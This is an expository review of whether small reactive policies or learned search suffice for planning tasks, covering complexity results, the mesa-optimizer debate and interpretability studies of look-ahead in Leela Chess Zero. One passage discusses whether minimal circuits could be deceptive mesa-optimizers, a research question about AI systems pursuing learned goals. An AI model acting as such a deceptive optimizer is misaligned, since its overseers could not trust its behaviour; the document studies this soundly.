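For tasks in which every action can be undone, Jonsson and colleagues found a small and fast policy, which is to take actions at random. If the goal is reachable, a random walk will eventually get there, and if the agent hasn't arrived after a calculated number of steps, it can conclude with high confidence that the goal is unreachable. Deciding whether a plan exists is still PSPACE-complete for these tasks, and the walk can be very long. With only ten yes-or-no facts, the general bound on its expected length is about 537 million steps. Because the agent does its trial and error by acting instead of planning, the policy is no use when actions take a lot of time or money, or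 when a mistake is permanent.

### Policies that are only roughly good

The theorem of Jonsson and colleagues requires only that the agent reach the goal, by any route. Bart Selman had earlier proved a similar theorem in *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity* (1994), but only for universal plans that always take a shortest route. That left open whether small plans could reach the goal by longer routes, as Blockhead does when it digs out the wrong block. The later theorem rules this out in general, but not in easy domains such as Blockhead's.

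Similar results exist for Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are decision problems where actions can have random outcomes and the agent collects rewards. In *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, Liberatore (2004) constructed MDPs with short descriptions whose best policies have no small circuit, unless NP lies in P/poly. He first had to separate the difficulty of finding a policy from the difficulty of writing it compactly, because a policy can be hard to find and still be short. Similarly, no program can solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, yet each answer is a single bit.

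In Liberatore's construction, the agent sees a randomly generated 3SAT puzzle and bets on whether it has a solution. All n variables are then set at random. A bet on "no solution" always earns a reward of 2. A bet on "solution" earns 2^(n+1) if the random settings solve the puzzle and 1 if they don't. With 20 variables and exactly one solution, the chance of hitting it is one in 1,048,576 and the reward is 2,097,152, so this bet earns almost 3 on average. If there is no solution, it earns 1. The best policy therefore has to determine whether each puzzle has a solution. Remembering past states doesn't help, since the current state already contains the whole puzzle.

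However, a much simpler policy that always bets on "no solution" does almost as well. The construction produces 8n³ random clauses, which is 64,000 for 20 variables. A random setting of the variables satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of solutions is 2^20 × (7/8)^64,000, or about 10^-3,705, and the simple policy will practically never be wrong. Liberatore's theorem is correct, but it concerns exactly optimal policies, and here a policy needs to be large only to earn the last tiny fraction of the reward.

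In *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (2002), Allender, Arora and colleagues constructed MDPs for which no small circuit computes even a rough approximation to the best policy, unless PSPACE lies in P/poly. Each state consists of n bits, and the next value of each bit depends only on the action and a few of the current bits, so the MDP has a compact description. The reward is 1 for reaching an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

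The construction is based on Arthur-Merlin games. Arthur is a fast program that can toss coins, and Merlin is a player with unlimited computing power who tries to convince Arthur that the answer to a yes-or-no problem is yes. Arthur asks random questions and checks the replies. If the true answer is yes, Merlin has a strategy that convinces Arthur. If it is no, Arthur will almost certainly reject the claim, whatever Merlin replies. A theorem from around 1990 shows that every problem in PSPACE has such a game.

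In the MDP, the agent plays Merlin and the environment plays Arthur. The state is a complete record of Arthur's computation, and each action sends Arthur one bit. The proof then has three steps:

1. Suppose a small circuit plays Merlin well enough to earn some modest fraction of the best possible reward, such as 1/n².
2. To answer a question from PSPACE, simulate the game many times with this circuit as Merlin, and answer yes if Arthur is ever convinced. When the true answer is yes, enough repetitions will make at least one success very likely. When it is no, Arthur will almost certainly never accept.
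3. The circuit and the simulation together are still of polynomial size, so small circuits could solve every problem in PSPACE.

If they can't, there are infinitely many sizes n at which no circuit of, for example, n³ gates achieves more than 1/n² of the optimum. The same holds for any other pair of polynomials. At n = 1,000, 1/n² would be one millionth. Allender and colleagues add that one can choose the problem so that every small policy does very badly on a substantial share of inputs. Under a stronger assumption, they rule out even policies that fall short of the optimum by an exponential factor.

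They contrast this with colouring the points of a network in three colours so that linked points always differ. If such a colouring exists, it takes little space to write down, even if it is hard to find, so more computing power could help find it. In their MDPs, no short policy exists, so more training cannot help unless the policy also grows.

### The state of the assumptions

These assumptions were still unproved in early December 2026. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, describes a public attempt by a team of AI agents to settle whether P equals NP, and states that nobody has proved the classes differ. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) discusses solutions to two other prize problems but none to P versus NP. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report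 talk of unpublished results, but no proof has appeared.

*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on 23 November that VP differs from VNP. VP versus VNP is the counterpart of P versus NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers, and researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. The proofs show that such circuits need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a function of a grid of numbers. They don't settle the question for policies, because a policy's circuit can use any logical operation.

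A proof that P differs from NP would not complete the argument of Jonsson and colleagues. They need the stronger statement that NP has no small circuits, including circuits that nobody could find. Allender and colleagues make the safer assumption that PSPACE has no small circuits. Because PSPACE contains NP, their assumption is true if NP has no small circuits, and it might be true even if NP has them.

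### When the policy is simpler than the value function

In the tasks above, the rules of the environment are simple but the right action is hard to compute. A compact agent for such a task would store the rules and search for its actions, however long that takes. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) shows that the reverse is also possible, with complex rules and a right action that is easy to compute.

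Feng and Zhong compare three things that an agent might represent: a model, which gives the next state and reward for each action; a policy; and a value function, which gives the total reward the agent can expect from a state if it acts optimally. In one family of MDPs, built from 3SAT, the model can be computed by circuits whose number of layers stays fixed as the problem grows and whose number of gates grows only polynomially. Computing the best policy and computing the value function are both NP-complete. Feng and Zhong generalise this family to other NP-complete problems, such as the knapsack problem.

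The other family is built from the circuit value problem, which is the problem of computing a given logic circuit's output for given inputs. In this family, shallow circuits can compute both the model and the best policy, but the value function is P-complete. P-complete problems are the hardest in P, and researchers doubt that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve them.

A policy can be easier to compute than the value function. In a simplified case, an agent must fill in the outputs of a large circuit one gate at a time and receives a reward at the end if the final output is 1. Its best policy is to fill in any gate whose inputs it already knows, which takes little computation. To predict the reward before it starts, it would have to evaluate every gate. An agent that chose actions by comparing their expected rewards would therefore do a lot of computation to find an action it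 could have chosen with a simple rule.

These results show that neither search nor a reactive policy is always more compact. A preference for short descriptions could lead to search in the 3SAT family and to a reactive policy in the circuit family. However, the results only cover what networks can represent, so they don't establish what networks will learn.

### Marking the points that need search

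A policy can use search only for the decisions that need it. The general policies that GPT-6 Astra wrote for Drexler and colleagues in 2026 can include a special kind of rule for those decisions.

An ordinary rule in these policies may allow several options, such as "pick up any block that is above the target". The policy is correct only if every option leads to the goal, so the agent can take any of them and never has to backtrack. With a "choose" rule, only one option has to lead to the goal. The program that runs the policy tries the options in turn, returning to the point of choice whenever one fails.

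In Sokoban, a wrong push can leave a box stuck for good. If two boxes are within reach and pushing one would make the puzzle unsolvable, an ordinary rule that permits both pushes is wrong, but a choose rule can offer both because the program can try the second if the first fails.

Choice depth measures how much a policy searches by counting the points in one execution where a choose rule offers at least two options. With k points and at most B options at each, the program may have to try up to B^k complete sequences. If each point has four options, three points give 64 sequences and thirty give about 10^18. A policy without choose rules has a choice depth of zero and follows a single path.

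The policy for Peg Solitaire is a compact example. The board has 33 holes. A move consists of jumping one peg over a neighbouring peg into an empty hole and removing the peg in between, and the aim is to finish with a single peg in a given hole. The policy has five rules:

1. If more than two pegs are left, choose a peg that can jump.
2. Choose a hole that it can jump to.
3. Make the jump.
4. End the move and return to the first rule.
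5. If exactly two pegs are left, jump into the goal hole and stop.

The first two are choose rules, because a legal jump can leave pegs that no later moves can remove. A policy could do without choose rules only if it had a feature that recognised every such jump, and computing that feature would amount to solving the rest of the puzzle. In the tests, this policy faced up to 33 real choices in one game, with up to 11 options each. The formula would allow 11^33 sequences, or about 2 × 10^34, but most wrong choices must have failed early, since the program solved 27 of 30 puzzles within half an hour each. When it also remembered the choice points it had already explored, it solved all 30.

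### Why policies without choices stay within P

Drexler and colleagues prove that a policy without choose rules can solve all the solvable tasks in a domain only if a fast program can decide which tasks are solvable. The proof applies to policies that pass a loop test, which guarantees that they stop on every task. They first show that such policies stop soon. The test guarantees that no combination of memory state and feature values occurs twice in an execution, so an execution can't have more steps than there are combinations.

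The two-rule policy for clearing a block uses two features, whether the hand is full and how many blocks are above the target. With 45 blocks, these have 2 × 45 = 90 combinations of values, so the robot must stop within 89 actions. The longest run takes 88. In general, a policy has a fixed number of features, and the range of each grows only polynomially with the number of objects, so the number of combinations does too.

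Each step of the policy takes polynomial time, there are polynomially many steps, and the policy never backtracks. One can therefore find out in polynomial time whether a task has a solution by running the policy and checking whether it reaches the goal, so plan existence for the domain is in P. If plan existence is NP-hard for some domain, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, no policy of this kind can cover that domain unless P equals NP.

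Choose rules raise the upper limit on a domain's complexity from P to NP. The plans are still short, so a program can check one quickly, but finding one may take exponentially many attempts. If the choice depth stays below a fixed number as the tasks grow, the domain remains in P, since at most three choices among n objects, for example, give only about n³ sequences to try. In NP-hard domains, the choice depth must therefore grow with the task, unless P equals NP.

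Because of the limit on length, no policy that passes the loop test can solve the Towers of Hanoi for every number of disks d, with or without choose rules, since moving d disks takes at least 2^d − 1 moves. Yet the agent with one bit of memory solves the puzzle with rules that are just as simple. It would fail the test because its few features don't show that it is making progress. The limit therefore comes from requiring a particular kind of guarantee and doesn't apply to reactive policies in general.

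### How the learned policies compare

All 43 learned policies together, including the 32 without choose rules, solved 1,709 of 1,890 test tasks, while Levitron, the strongest conventional planner in the comparison, solved 1,398. The totals conceal a reversal:

| Policies | Test tasks | Solved by the policies | Solved by Levitron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 without choose rules | 1,500 | 1,486 | 1,117 |
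| 11 with choose rules | 390 | 223 | 281 |

The policies with choose rules solved only 57% of their tasks, compared with the planner's 72%.

The use of choose rules matches complexity theory well. The policies have none in domains where deciding whether a plan exists is known to be in P, such as rearranging blocks or delivering parcels by lorry and aeroplane. They have them in domains where this problem is NP-complete, such as the card game FreeCell, and in Sokoban, where it is PSPACE-complete. But the model also added unnecessary choose rules when it had to work with weaker features, so a choose rule only suggests that a domain is hard. A correct policy without one shows that deciding whether a plan exists in that domain is in P.

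Policies for the hard domains also cost more to learn. Most of the policies without choose rules took one proposal from the model and cost between $1 and $2.50. FreeCell, Sokoban and two others took 11 to 20 proposals and cost about $30 to $73. The most expensive policy, for one of the two Sokoban test sets, has 182 rules, 50 of them choose rules, and solved 3 of 30 tasks. Levitron solved 27 of the same 30. Unless NP equals PSPACE, some Sokoban puzzles need solutions too long for any policy that passes the loop test, so no such policy can solve all of Sokoban.

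A large number of choices does not by itself predict failure. In Snake, a planning version of the video game, successful runs passed through as many as 11,530 choices, and the policy still solved 23 of 30 tasks, against 18 for the best conventional planner. A run with so many choices can succeed only if nearly every choice goes well at the first or second attempt, so the rules evidently left few bad options.

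### Ordinary sizes, ordinary cases and short searches

These theorems don't give the size of a good policy for chess, because they describe what happens as problems grow without limit, and chess has only 64 squares. For a problem of fixed size, some finite circuit always plays perfectly, but the theorems don't determine whether it needs a million gates or 10^40. Even the difference between polynomial and exponential growth may not matter at moderate sizes, since 2^n does not overtake n^10 until n reaches 59. A network's weakness in long forced mates may have a similar cause to the difficulty of 3SAT, but showing this would need separate evidence.

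Most of the theorems also require success in every solvable situation. An agent that meets only some situations may do very well with a small policy, as Liberatore's bets show. The result of Allender and colleagues is harder to avoid because it covers poor policies and large numbers of inputs, but they designed their MDPs to be hard, and there is no reason to expect a warehouse or a road network to encode Arthur's questions.

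The theorems give search only limited support, because they apply to every small, fast system, including those that search. An engineer could in principle build a single circuit that performs AlphaGo Zero's whole computation for a move, including both the network and its 1,600-path search. This circuit would be some thousands of times larger than the network and would grow polynomially if the network did, so in any domain where no small circuit plays well, AlphaGo Zero's method would fail along with the bare network. Search has an advantage in these domains only if it can run for as long as the problem requires, which could be exponentially long in the worst case. In practice, conventional planners also run out of time. On the larger of the two Sokoban test sets, the best planner solved 46 of 90 tasks within the half-hour limit, and the language model's policy, with 18 rules and at most a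 few dozen real choices per solution, solved 40.

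## Whether training favours heuristics or search

Many tasks can be solved by either a small reactive policy or a search, and complexity theory does not determine which one an agent will use. Programmers make that choice when they write an agent by hand, but a neural network gets its policy from gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's parameters to reduce its errors. Gradient descent may find one policy much more readily than another that makes equally few errors on the training data. Researchers call this tendency an inductive bias and disagree about whether it favours search.

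### The compression argument

The maze example of Hubinger and colleagues is the simplest case of a more general argument. Go and chess have vast numbers of positions, but tree search guided by heuristics plays well in all of them. A network that used this one method would not need separate instructions for each kind of position. If training favours compressed policies, it should favour search. Hubinger and colleagues expect nearly every training process to favour simplicity somewhat, because developers often penalise large parameters, networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty, and a network of limited size has to use its capacity economically.

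John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, drew a stronger conclusion. Others had suggested that training would produce a collection of separate computations, each active in some situations and steering towards things that had correlated with reward in the past. Wentworth thought one could probably rule this out, to the extent that describing such a collection takes many more bits than describing a search with a simple objective.

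He expects compact policies because more parameter settings produce them. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, each either 0 or 1. If a policy depends on 300 of them, the other 700 can take any values, so 2^700 settings give that policy. A policy that depends on 400 parameters has only 2^600 settings. If training picked settings at random, it would be 2^100 times as likely to pick the first policy. Gradient descent doesn't pick at random, but it starts from a random point, and a larger region of settings should be easier to reach.

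Hubinger and colleagues also have an argument from the variety of situations, which does not depend on description length. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Suppose training supplies P bits and the environment has N kinds of situation, each requiring a completely different policy. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of search at run time uses up f(x) bits of training. The remaining training goes into heuristics and has to be divided among the N kinds of situation, so the total for each is

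(P − f(x))/N + x.

For example, suppose P is 10,000 and each bit of search uses 100 bits of training. With 10 kinds of situation, a network without search gets 1,000 bits for each kind, and a network with 20 bits of search gets 820. With 1,000 kinds, the network without search gets 10 bits for each, and the network with search gets 28. Search becomes worthwhile when N, the number of kinds, exceeds 100.

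Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its weak point is the assumption that every kind of situation needs a completely different policy. The delivery robot's four rules work on every grid, so training them improves performance on all the grids at once, and the division by N does not apply. The formula favours search in varied environments only if the situations share no structure that general rules could exploit.

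### A fixed budget of computation

In a 2022 reply to the compression argument, Ivan Vendrov suggested that its idea of simplicity came from human programmers, who value short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Description length doesn't measure how long a program takes to run. Vendrov's extreme example was bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but it needs an average of 3.6 million shuffles to sort ten items.

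Deep learning, as Vendrov described it, solves a different problem, which is to find the parameters that give the best approximate answers within a fixed budget of computation and memory. The network might have 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions in each step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. A search has to generate and evaluate its candidates within the same budget, taking computation that the network could have used for better heuristics. Vendrov's example of a strong player without search was AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which he thought very unlikely to evaluate many possibilities before acting. That was a judgement about its behaviour, since he had not examined the network's internal computation.

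Vendrov allowed for several exceptions. In randomised mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to exploit, search takes little or no extra computation, and a preference for short descriptions could lead training to favour it. Evolution may be another exception, because a genome is too small to specify a brain in detail and so favours compact designs. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck because it sets each parameter directly, but future training methods might, for example if many computers had to share updates over slow connections. Vendrov also limited his claim to search. Training could still produce systems that pursue goals without searching, such as more elaborate versions of a thermostat, which compares the actual temperature with a desired one without considering alternatives.

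Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on running time to discourage search, because training would work out heuristics in advance. They also conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* describes tasks for which this conjecture looks doubtful. Suppose a circuit must classify images using examples supplied with each problem. A table of answers grows with every new set of examples, while a learning procedure stays the same size and so is smaller once there are enough problems. That procedure can itself be a search for a rule that fits the examples.

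A commenter on the post replied that the alternative to search need not be a lookup table. The commenter argued that whatever pressure removes unnecessary computation from a fast program should also replace a search with its result, or with a combination of very good heuristics. This holds only where such heuristics exist, and they probably do not exist for the tasks that Jonsson and colleagues constructed.

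### Recursion and loops

Wentworth answered Vendrov by describing a more efficient kind of search. A person planning a trip to the shops when time is short looks for a gap in the calendar and then chooses the shop nearest to wherever they will be, rather than inventing complete plans and rejecting the bad ones. An agent can produce heuristics like this with a general method, which is to ignore most of the constraints, solve the easier problem, and use the solution as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls makes the shortest route a straight line, and the agent can use the length of that line to decide which corridors to explore first. The same heuristic works for many destinations, so the agent doesn't have to learn new heuristics for every goal.

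Wentworth also argued that large problems often contain smaller ones of the same kind. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle may consist of a route to Sacramento and another from there to Seattle. A procedure that accepts any start and destination can solve the whole problem and both of its parts, which makes it more useful than a procedure with one fixed goal. He therefore expected training to favour a general search that can take on new goals.

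Vendrov became considerably more willing to expect search as a result, despite its cost. He still rejected the compression argument for current networks, and he thought the point about recursion applied only to recurrent networks, which pass intermediate results through the same parameters again and again. (The two also used the word "search" differently, which accounts for some of their disagreement.)

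An unfinished blog post, *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, discusses why loops are difficult for neural networks. A search program is short because it contains the instructions for generating and evaluating a candidate only once, and the computer repeats them. An ordinary network uses each parameter once per pass. To repeat an evaluation twenty times in succession, it needs twenty copies of the instructions in different layers, so the search program is no longer short, and training has to find each copy separately. Transformers avoid some of this duplication because they apply the same parameters at every position in the text, which lets them run the same instructions in parallel. But each layer has its own parameters, so they can't reuse one layer's instructions for the next step.

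The post adds that gradient descent is bad at building parts that are useful only in combination, because it adjusts each parameter as though the others stayed the same. Hubinger and colleagues had raised a similar concern, which they call reachability. A search algorithm may bring no benefit until much of it is in place, and training would then have no series of small improvements to follow. These are reasons to expect that search is hard to learn, but they do not show that it is impossible. The post also mentions research in which simplified transformers learned to carry out a form of gradient descent internally. One explanation is that a layer's attention mechanism is already close to a single step of gradient descent, so each layer has little left to learn.

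### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers can show how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose a heuristic takes 200 bits to write down, so that k heuristics take 200k bits. Suppose a search needs 20,000 bits for its world model, 500 for its objective and 2,000 for the search routine, or 22,500 in total. Search then has the shorter description if the alternative is a bag of at least 113 heuristics. A bag of 10,000 would be about 89 times as long as the search. Other assumptions move the threshold a long way in either direction:

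| Assumption | Extra bits that search needs | Heuristics needed before search is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| The network stores everything once | 22,500 | 113 |
| The heuristics also rely on the world model | 2,500 | 13 |
| The network needs a separate copy of the model for each of four steps | 82,500 | 413 |
| The world takes 5 million bits to model | 5,002,500 | 25,013 |

The second row may apply to networks that learn to predict their surroundings for other reasons, since they would already have learned the model. The last row is more like a messy environment where a few rough rules are enough to act well.

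The result for computation is different. If an agent has 30 options at each step and considers every sequence of four steps, it must evaluate 30^4 = 810,000 sequences. Vendrov's hypothetical network can do 5 billion multiplications and additions, or about 6,200 per sequence. That is barely enough to connect one layer of 78 neurons to another, yet the network must use those operations to predict four steps and judge the outcome. Its 100 kilobytes of memory provide less than one bit per sequence. Divided among 10,000 heuristics, the 5 billion operations would allow 500,000 for each.

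If predicting one step takes five layers, the network can predict all the sequences side by side in 20 layers, then find the best by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, which takes another 20 rounds. A network of 50 layers is therefore deep enough, but it is far too narrow. Looking two steps further ahead would raise the number of sequences to 729 million and leave about seven operations for each.

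Good heuristics reverse this result as well. If they reduce the 30 options to the three most promising, only 81 sequences remain, with about 62 million operations for each. The network would then combine heuristics with search, as AlphaGo Zero does by design. Search also takes less computation if many sequences lead to the same place. On an open grid there are 256 ways to take four moves, but they end in only 25 cells. Finally, a network that runs a thousand times before acting, as a language model can when it writes out its reasoning, has a thousand times the computation and can reuse the same parameters in every run.

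A preference for short descriptions favours search when the world is simple to model but would take many heuristics to cover. A limit on computation favours heuristics when there are many options and few ways to rule them out. Both conditions hold in chess, and neither description length nor computation alone predicts what a network trained on it will learn.

### Which kind of simplicity

The compression argument also requires training to favour policies with short descriptions, rather than policies that are simple in some other sense. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (*In-context learning and Occam's razor*, 2025) note that learning algorithms usually limit complexity by ad hoc means, and they see a need for measures of complexity that training could minimise directly. A common method is to penalise the sum of the squared parameters, which keeps the parameters small but does not necessarily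 give them a short description.

In a comment on Hubinger's *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), John Maxwell distinguished smoothness from having a short description. A line that moves up or down a little at random at every step is fairly smooth, but describing it requires a record of every step. A tall square wave can be described in one sentence, even though it jumps between two values. Penalising large parameters makes a network's output smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the parameters to fewer digits shortens the description without making the output smoother. Maxwell added that search programs and trained networks could both be compressible without having much else in common, just as cats and dogs are both mammals.

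Vendrov also objected that if training really found policies with short descriptions, developers should be able to shrink a large language model to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. He knew of reductions only to about half before performance fell sharply. One reply was that a network that needs only half of its parameters is already much simpler than it might have been. Failure to shrink a network is also weak evidence that no shorter version exists, because current methods may be unable to find one.

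Hubinger argues in his post that simplicity still matters for very large networks, even though they have room for complicated policies. He points to double descent, a pattern in which the error on new data falls as a network grows, rises when the network is just large enough to fit all its training data, and then falls again. Networks larger than this all fit the training data perfectly, so a better fit can't explain why the larger ones generalise better. He infers that the larger networks find solutions whose essential content is simpler, even though they have more parameters.

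Commenters doubted how widely this inference applies. One noted that the pattern disappears if developers stop training when performance on new data stops improving, as they usually do. Rohin Shah expected powerful AI systems to be too small to fit all their data, in which case the argument would not apply to them. Shah also thought the case for mesa-optimizers did not depend on this argument, because human brains are also too small to fit all their data and still search.

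The length of training may matter too. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to answer new ones correctly. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023) attributes this to a bias towards patterns that generalise well but take longer to learn. If so, a network could rely on heuristics for much of its training and later replace them with a general procedure. But Nikankin and colleagues found that the heuristics Pythia learned early for arithmetic lasted to the end of training.

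### An experiment on learning to search

Saparov and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether training finds a search algorithm when one is available, in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. They gave small transformers a list of one-way links between points, with a start and a goal, and trained them to name the next point on a path to the goal. The task is equivalent to a simple kind of proof. For example, given that Alice is a mammal, that mammals are warm-blooded and that warm-blooded animals can shiver, the first step in proving that Alice can shiver is to infer that she is warm-blooded. Other facts, such as that mammals have fur, don't help prove this.

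The difficulty depends on how many steps the network must look ahead to distinguish the right branch from the wrong ones. In ordinary random graphs this number is usually one or two, and larger numbers are exponentially rarer. The researchers therefore also made a balanced set of graphs, in which each number of steps was equally common and simple shortcuts did not help. All the networks in this comparison had six layers and trained on 883 million examples with at most 41 points.

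The network trained on balanced graphs was almost perfect on every kind of graph. The network trained on ordinary random graphs did badly at five steps, although its training had included such cases. The first result shows that a network of this size can learn a general procedure, which would have solved the random graphs as well. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that a strong enough preference for short descriptions could produce a general maze-solver from a single maze. In this experiment, the preference was too weak to produce a general procedure even from hundreds of millions of random graphs, because too few of them required one.

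To find out what the successful networks had learned, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights, recorded which changes affected the answer, and reconstructed the flow of information for 2,000 inputs. For almost all of these inputs, they found an algorithm they call path-merging. For each point, the network keeps a set of other points reachable from it. If the set for point 1 includes point 3, and the set for point 3 includes point 5, the next layer adds point 5 to the set for point 1. The network does this for all points at once, and the sets can double in size with every layer.

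Path-merging avoids the main requirements in the calculation above. The network never lists complete paths, and for 41 points it needs to record at most 1,681 facts about which point leads to which. Because the sets can double, it also needs few layers, so storing the merging step separately in each layer is practical. The result is evidence against the view that gradient descent can rarely learn a procedure made of several dependent steps. However, a network trained on distances of up to 12 steps could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer. Its merges often combined smaller sets than they could have, and training did not reward merging larger ones.

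Larger graphs made the procedure much harder to find. For each graph size, the researchers trained 14 eight-layer networks from different random parameters, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Increasing the size of the network did not help. On graphs of up to 31 points, larger networks were quicker to reach a mediocre solution, where training tends to get stuck, but no quicker to get from there to the correct one. We would expect this if the obstacle is finding the algorithm through training, since a larger network has more room for the algorithm but does not make it easier to find. The results were similar when the researchers expressed the links as sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

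Saparov and colleagues also let networks search one step at a time, using a written record of the points they had already visited. Each pass then had to carry out only one step instead of the whole search, and three layers were enough for graphs of every size tested. But the networks still had to learn to take each step correctly, and they had more trouble learning as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation in total.

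These were very small networks trained on a single task, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently. They also suggest training on easy graphs before hard ones, or using looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. A looped network would not need to learn each step of a search separately, and some recurrent networks trained on Sokoban have learned to plan.

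## How experiments detect look-ahead inside a network

A network that plays well may be looking ahead, or it may just have very good heuristics. Look-ahead means computing representations of future moves or states and using them to choose the present action. Search also requires evaluating several candidates and choosing among them based on those evaluations. Researchers usually test for these parts separately, and have found some in networks where the others are missing or hard to detect.

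### Four kinds of test

Researchers can test for look-ahead with a probe, a simple model trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. They record the activity while the network chooses its current move, then train the probe to predict a later move from that activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about the later move.

However, the network may not use that information. The delivery robot with four rules never considers a future step, but a probe could learn to predict its next few moves from its record of where it and the nearest package are. Researchers therefore use probes too simple to do much computation of their own, and compare them with probes trained on the raw input or on an untrained network. Even a probe that passes these checks may be detecting only a correlation. For example, if a chess network has a heuristic for attacks along an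 open file, its activity would predict a rook move on that file even if the network never represents the move.

In an intervention, researchers change a network's internal activity and check whether its present action changes too. The simplest kind, also used in the arithmetic and Othello studies, deletes or replaces the activity in one place. If play gets worse, the network was using something stored there, though not necessarily a future move. A more informative intervention replaces the future actions represented in the network with different ones and checks whether the agent carries them out.

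Another test is to let the network run longer before it acts. A search could use the extra time to examine more possibilities, but the time might also help any calculation that proceeds in stages, such as adding long numbers column by column, which involves no search.

Researchers can also block the usual route with a new wall or change the goal. An agent that works out consequences should change its first step, well before it reaches the wall, while an agent that has memorised a route will walk into the wall. But an agent can also get around a new wall without look-ahead by using a general rule, such as following the right-hand wall.

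### Future moves in Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues applied probes and interventions to Leela Chess Zero's policy network without its usual search. The network has 15 layers and treats each square as a separate item, so the researchers had an obvious place to look for signs of a future move.

The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but that are difficult for a much smaller network. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The checkmate is the third move, counting each player's turn as one move. The researchers wanted to know whether Leela uses information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

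For each puzzle, the researchers altered the position slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the original solution no longer worked. They chose alterations that the small network barely reacted to, so that simple heuristics would be unlikely to explain the results. They then used activation patching, replacing Leela's activity for one square in one layer with its activity on the altered position. Patching the third move's destination square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

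Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that often copies information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. Deleting the connection between those two squares, one of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together usually had a smaller effect.

Other heads connect squares that a particular piece can move between. If the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the rook's destination square. They did the same for knight and bishop moves. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. This is the best evidence against a mere correlation, because no rook is on h4 yet, and the squares it would attack from there matter only in a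 position that may arise later. However, a learned rule for recognising this type of checkmate might use the same squares and connections, so the experiment does not fully exclude pattern recognition.

A probe predicted the third move's destination correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. Its accuracy was high partly because Leela had solved all the puzzles and the opponent's reply was easy to foresee. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent moved to the square the player had just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles, where deleting the special connection did less than deleting the rest of the head. Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several.

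*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines. The fifth move's destination influenced Leela's choice in most types of puzzle, and a probe could recover a little information about the seventh move. The head in layer 12 carries information back from these later moves too. It responds most strongly when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves somewhere else, whether at the start of the line or several moves later. Leela might therefore have a general method for following a line, or a general rule about exchanges. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

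Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, to which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities. Disturbing the square where the line starting with B would continue on the third move often made Leela more likely to play A immediately, and vice versa. Leela therefore uses information about later moves in both lines. The result is weaker evidence that Leela compares the lines. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 100%, so anything that lowers B's score makes A more likely, even if the network scores each line separately.

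### When Leela looks ahead and plays something else

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela's look-ahead can work normally without determining the move Leela plays. They converted the network's activity after each layer directly into move probabilities, which shows what Leela would have played if it had stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the probabilities from an earlier layer favored the right move but the final output did not.

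The earlier experiments gave similar results on puzzles that Leela failed, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. A probe could decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solved. Like AlphaGo Zero's network, Leela estimates who will win as well as choosing a move. In 97% of the failed puzzles, it rated the position after the right move above the position after the move it chose. Its policy therefore evidently does not choose moves by comparing these ratings, as a one-step search would.

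The right move involved a sacrifice in 87% of the failed puzzles, and Leela usually played a quieter move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the last layers increasingly favour safe positions. When they adjusted the activity in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of these puzzles. With the same adjustment on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

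Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training data on the failed puzzles, and on average 93% of the search's visits went to the right move, so the training target did not cause the failures. They attribute the failures to caution, which is a good heuristic in ordinary games but which Leela also applies in rare positions where it is wrong.

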